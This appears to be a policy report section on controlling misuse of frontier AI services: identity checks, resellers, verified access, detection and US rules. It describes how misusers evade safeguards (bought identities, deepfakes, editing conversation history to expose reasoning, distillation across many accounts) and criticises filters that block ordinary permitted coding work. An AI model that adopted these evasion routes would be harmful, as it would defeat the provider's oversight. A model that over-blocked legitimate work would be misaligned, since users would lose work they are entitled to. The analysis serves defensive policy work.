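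Developers can mark weights so that investigators can trace modified copies, but a determined misuser can remove the marks. Watching public copies has little effect on ordinary users, but tracking what individuals do would affect them more. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research.

Monitoring is mainly useful for correcting the forecasts that developers make before release, because it can't take tools away from misusers who already have them. If a developer's test predicted four extra attacks and the tools later added six more, the developer should account for that underestimate in the next test and run the new model with the best frameworks and uncensoring programs that the community built for the old one.

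## Controls on accounts, resellers and hosting platforms

A company that keeps its model closed can choose its customers, but some of the harmless people it turns away pay someone else for access. For example, Anthropic bans use from China, so some students and programmers there buy from resellers. Their money helps maintain pools of accounts that rival laboratories and fraudsters also use.

Selling directly to these people would take away only part of the resellers' business, because many customers also use resellers for their lower prices. Anthropic also has reasons for the ban besides misuse by individuals. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that companies under Chinese control can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their employees would prefer.

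That reasoning applies much better to a company than to a student, so Anthropic could in principle serve students and exclude firms, but a laboratory could pose as many students. In February 2026 Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its arrangements for education, security research and start-ups. It tightened verification for all three, which also affects honest applicants in countries it serves.

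### From regional limits to photo ID

Anthropic's basic controls require a foreign phone number, an overseas payment card and a matching billing address. Chinese companies could meet these requirements through subsidiaries abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions. A programmer in Singapore can now lose access because of who owns her employer, even if her work has nothing to do with China.

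In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identity so thoroughly, although Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* says OpenAI had announced government ID checks a year earlier. Anthropic did not say what share of users it would check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Qian reached Claude from mainland China through a connection in Singapore without being asked for ID.

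By September, Anthropic could require an identity check when it saw signs that somebody was reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it banned accounts that failed. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual must have an original passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic does not accept scans, digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, stores the pictures collected for the check. Anthropic can look at them, for example during an appeal, but says it does not train models on them.

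### Evasion and deterrence

Qian argues that every barrier has produced a trade in getting around it. Phone checks created demand for rented foreign numbers, and card requirements created demand for overseas payment cards. To get past photo checks, sellers can use AI-generated documents and deepfake video, or pay real people to complete the checks. She says, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents recruit these people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America. Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, provides a better-documented precedent. Merchants sold iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30 each.

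Someone who buys another person's facial data to open a Claude account can also use it to open a fraudulent bank account, and the person whose face it is may have to deal with the consequences. An identity check meant to prevent misuse of AI can therefore add to ordinary identity fraud.

The reply to Qian is that a barrier can be worth having even if people get around it, because evasion costs money and some misusers will give up. The cost per request depends on how long each account lasts. Suppose a verified identity costs $30. Zhipu sent about 3 million exchanges through 273 accounts in ten days, so buying an identity for each account would have cost about $8,200, or 0.3 cents per exchange. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in a similar period, so identities for its accounts would have cost about $161,000, or 54 cents per request.

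These figures are only illustrative, since passing a live check may cost more than an iris scan and the accounts may not have carried equal traffic. Identity checks still seem to deter people much more when the provider also finds and bans accounts quickly. If each ban costs the operator $30, that adds about 54 cents per request when the ban comes after 56 requests, but only about 0.3 cents when it comes after 11,000.

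Resellers also spread the cost of an identity across their customers, so ordinary demand weakens the deterrent. If 20 customers share an account, a $30 identity adds $1.50 to what each one pays, including any misuser among them. A misuser who had to buy the identity alone would pay the full $30 and would also have to find a seller.

It is still unclear how much misuse the checks prevent. In May 2026, a month after the photo checks began, Qian still found Claude tokens selling for about a seventh of the official price. This fits her argument, but Anthropic was checking only some users, and resellers with other income could have covered the extra cost. Just Security reports that sellers replaced banned accounts within hours, but this does not show whether every misuser carried on.

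A better test would compare the price of resold Claude access before and after Anthropic tightened a check, alongside the price of resold access to another company's model whose checks had not changed. If only Claude's price rose, the check probably made access scarcer. Anthropic could also estimate how many banned misusers return, how long they take and how much they misuse Claude afterwards. A fall in total misuse would mean the check had deterred some people, even if the most determined came back, while no change would mean the activity had only moved. Returning misusers are hard to recognise, though, because someone who comes back under a new identity looks like a new customer.

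### Four kinds of control

Identity checks are one of four broad approaches, which affect different misusers and put different costs on everyone else.

| Approach | How it works | Misuse it affects most | Main cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The provider matches an account to a document and a face | Operations that need many accounts | Giving up personal data, or losing access without the right document |
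| Verified access | The provider reserves sensitive abilities for users it has vetted | Requests for help with hacking or dangerous biology | Refused requests, and paperwork for professionals |
| Detection across accounts | The provider looks for linked accounts and suspicious requests | Large campaigns with repeated patterns | Stored conversations and mistaken bans |
| Duties on intermediaries | Resellers, model hosts and marketplaces check customers or content | Misuse that relies on services anyone can find | Fewer services, and removal of lawful material |

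An identity check identifies only whoever opened the account. It does not identify a reseller's customers, and it does not stop someone from using a stolen API key, because the key's owner is a real customer who would pass the check.

### Verified access for sensitive work

With verified access, most people can use a model without proving who they are, and only those who want its riskier abilities have to apply. Anthropic started by giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations in April 2026, through Project Glasswing, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

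OpenAI chose a wider programme that month, saying in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It argued that it should not decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Vetted members of the top tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled programs without their source code.

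OpenAI's approach is better for small security firms and independent testers, who would rarely get onto a list of 40. It also creates many more privileged accounts for criminals to steal or buy. OpenAI has required individual members to use a hardware-backed passkey since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The passkey depends on a physical device, so a thief cannot use the account with a stolen password alone. A dishonest member could still log in and submit other people's requests.

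Anthropic has since moved towards a broader system, and its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense, and Anthropic works with the US government to review new applicants for Specialized Access. Anyone can still use Anthropic's general models to review code or find flaws in their own software, but its filters may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack works.

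The programme also deals with leaked keys. Members with Defense Access must stop using API keys by 15 December 2026, and until then their keys expire every seven days, so a key that a thief found in an old phone app would probably no longer work.

Verified access also gives misusers fewer legitimate users to hide among. With a misuser among only 40 known organisations, investigators have fewer innocent accounts to rule out. This advantage shrinks as OpenAI's programme grows.

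Anthropic thinks trusted-user programmes are the only safe option for advanced biology. Its September 2026 report describes researchers who redesigned toxins, apparently to develop medicines. The same work could produce weapons, and request filters cannot reliably distinguish between the two purposes.

Checking an applicant's identity does not reveal their intentions either, because a scientist at a state laboratory can pass the check with genuine documents. Anthropic's cyber programme therefore also considers whom the applicant works for, whether anyone else could gain use of the abilities, and whether a government could compel access. These criteria are sensible, but they will exclude some honest researchers because of where they work.

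### Detection and what the provider keeps

Detection can cover every user without checking anyone's identity. Some signs of misuse are visible without reading conversations. Anthropic noticed in February, for example, that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Signs like these help detect distillation, which needs a lot of traffic. They work less well for hacking, since Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous accounts often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used. An investigator usually has to see what the user was trying to do to find those accounts.

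When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required conversations to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that this carried "real costs for us with customers". Many businesses had previously arranged for the company to keep nothing. Anthropic lists abuse of these arrangements among the ways that state-linked researchers evaded its controls.

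Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that customers objected. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data on cloud storage they control. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic considers this protection equivalent to keeping no data, while still letting it police malicious use. The system was not yet available in October, and because it is for organisations, a person with an ordinary subscription would not get the same choice.

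In a September advisory, three US agencies recommended that providers share intelligence and change a model's responses when they suspect distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Sharing intelligence helps when a banned group moves to another provider, as Zhipu did. Changing responses needs more care. A wrongly suspected customer could at least appeal a ban, but if the provider quietly gives her worse answers, she may never find out why her work went badly.

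Other defences make the stolen material less useful without identifying anyone. Claude now provides summaries of its reasoning, which are less useful as training data than the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier part of a conversation, a common way to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning. These measures have little effect on most users, though some honest developers also edit conversations.

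### Duties on resellers, hosts and marketplaces

A duty works only if the business has a reason to obey it. Transfer stations already break Anthropic's terms, and Qian says they are also technically illegal in China, because AI services there need official registration and a security assessment. Larger operators run more risk of punishment than small ones, which usually escape it, so pressure on the largest might leave a market of many small stations that would be even harder to trace.

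Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program sets conditions for security firms that use its models for clients. The firm must apply for each service separately, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Its own staff must operate the model, and clients receive only finished work, such as a report or repaired code, so they cannot use the firm as a reseller. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves, such as a code scanner, which delays some useful services.

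A lighter duty would be enough for ordinary aggregators in most cases. They could attach a stable code to each customer's requests without giving the provider the customer's name. If one customer misused the model, the provider could ask the aggregator to deal with that customer instead of blocking all of the aggregator's customers. Customers could hide less easily among one another's requests, but they would not have to prove their identity to every model company.

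Model hosts and skill marketplaces handle files instead of requests, so their duties would differ. Hugging Face could respond faster to reports and stop promoting models made specifically for abuse. ClawHub already scans the skills it lists, though imperfectly. Requiring hosts and marketplaces to inspect everything before publication would cost more, and a large company could afford it much more easily than a volunteer project.

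### Why the September report found almost no Fable misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved its most capable models, Fable and the more restricted Mythos models. That case was a distillation attempt, apparently Zhipu's effort to copy Fable's hacking abilities. The rarity of such cases is evidence about controls, though it has several possible explanations.

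According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable on 9 June, suspended it three days later because of a government order, and restored it on 1 July. Fable was therefore available for about 66 of the period's 274 days, or 24%. If it accounted for 10% of Claude use while it was available, and misusers chose models in the same proportions as everyone else, each case would have about a 2.4% chance of involving Fable. The chance of finding no Fable cases among 30 independent cases would then be about 48%, even if the safeguards did nothing. If Fable accounted for half of use, that chance would fall to about 2%. Finding no Fable cases is therefore weak evidence that the safeguards worked, unless Fable was very popular.

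Price probably mattered to some misusers. Fable cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. After 7 July, subscribers were due to pay for Fable with usage credits, so resellers could no longer offer it cheaply by splitting a flat monthly plan. But someone using a stolen key does not pay the bill. Price later became less of an obstacle. In September Anthropic made it 75% cheaper to reuse text the model had already processed, and by October its Max plans included some Fable use. If price was the main obstacle, Anthropic's next report should contain more Fable cases.

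The safeguards have the most direct support as an explanation, because they led Zhipu to give up on Fable. This is good evidence that they changed one group's behaviour but weaker evidence that they prevented harm, because Zhipu carried on with less protected models and then released GLM-5.3, which had strong hacking abilities. Nobody knows how much better GLM-5.3 would have been with Fable's help.

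The safeguards also affect how investigators count cases by model. When Fable's filters flag a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, so a criminal who chose Fable might appear in the records as an Opus case. Quartz (2026) reports that Fable handled more than 95% of early sessions by itself, but attempts at misuse should be concentrated in the rest.

Finally, Anthropic may have missed some misuse, or left it out of a report on its most notable cases. By September, it might not yet have found a campaign that began in August. The White House also accused Moonshot of using Fable, which, if true, would add at least one more case.

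The evidence is stronger for Mythos. One criminal attacked about thirty AI companies while looking for an unreleased version of Claude, so there was criminal demand for restricted models. Yet Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. Limited access probably explains most of the absence of attempts.

Fable's short availability and its safeguards both seem likely to have contributed. Anthropic could help separate the two effects by publishing confirmed misuse cases per million requests for Fable and Opus over the same weeks. The figures would need to include attempts that Fable blocked or passed to Opus.

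The safeguards also inconvenienced harmless users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably safe. After Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software flaws, Anthropic added a filter that stopped their technique in over 99% of cases but interrupted ordinary coding more often. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so the new filter disrupted programmers' work while adding very little protection.

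### When to act on a shared layer

Banning misusers one at a time works badly when replacement accounts are cheap. Acting on something all misusers need can then work better, if few substitutes exist and lawful users lose little. Taking down servers that ran pirated copies of Cobalt Strike did little harm to lawful users, because licensed security testers didn't need those copies.

Some shared layers are easy to control but serve mainly lawful users. Payment companies' pressure on image-model sites, for example, also affected people who made lawful adult images. For these layers a narrower rule is better, even if it takes more work to enforce. Action against individuals makes more sense than controlling a shared layer when a few people cause most of the harm and cannot easily return, or when investigators need to find victims.

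The June suspension of Fable is an extreme example of a broad control. The US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Better identity records might have allowed a narrower response, although the driving licences Anthropic accepts as proof of identity usually do not show nationality. The same records would make it easier for a government to exclude foreigners routinely.

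If misusers have substitutes, a broad control may only lead them to switch, as some users of pirated Cobalt Strike did. The control can still be worthwhile if the substitute is harder to find, costs more or does less damage. It is not worthwhile if misusers move to a service that nobody monitors and lawful users lose access to the original.

### What US proposals would require

Recent American rules and bills deal more with computing power and distillation than with resold accounts. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the rule requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting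 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips also need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to such companies.

This check covers customers of the relatively few businesses that run large data centres full of advanced chips. A student is unlikely to rent computing power on that scale. A separate bill to extend export controls to remote access has passed the House of Representatives.

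The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill announced in October, bears more directly on the reseller problem. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define distillation attacks and write standards for preventing them, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). The standards would be voluntary, so they would not require a provider to check its customers or an aggregator to identify them.

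The chip rule and this bill would both do little to restrict a transfer station directly, because it can run on an ordinary rented computer. The advanced chips that process its customers' requests belong to Anthropic or its cloud partners.
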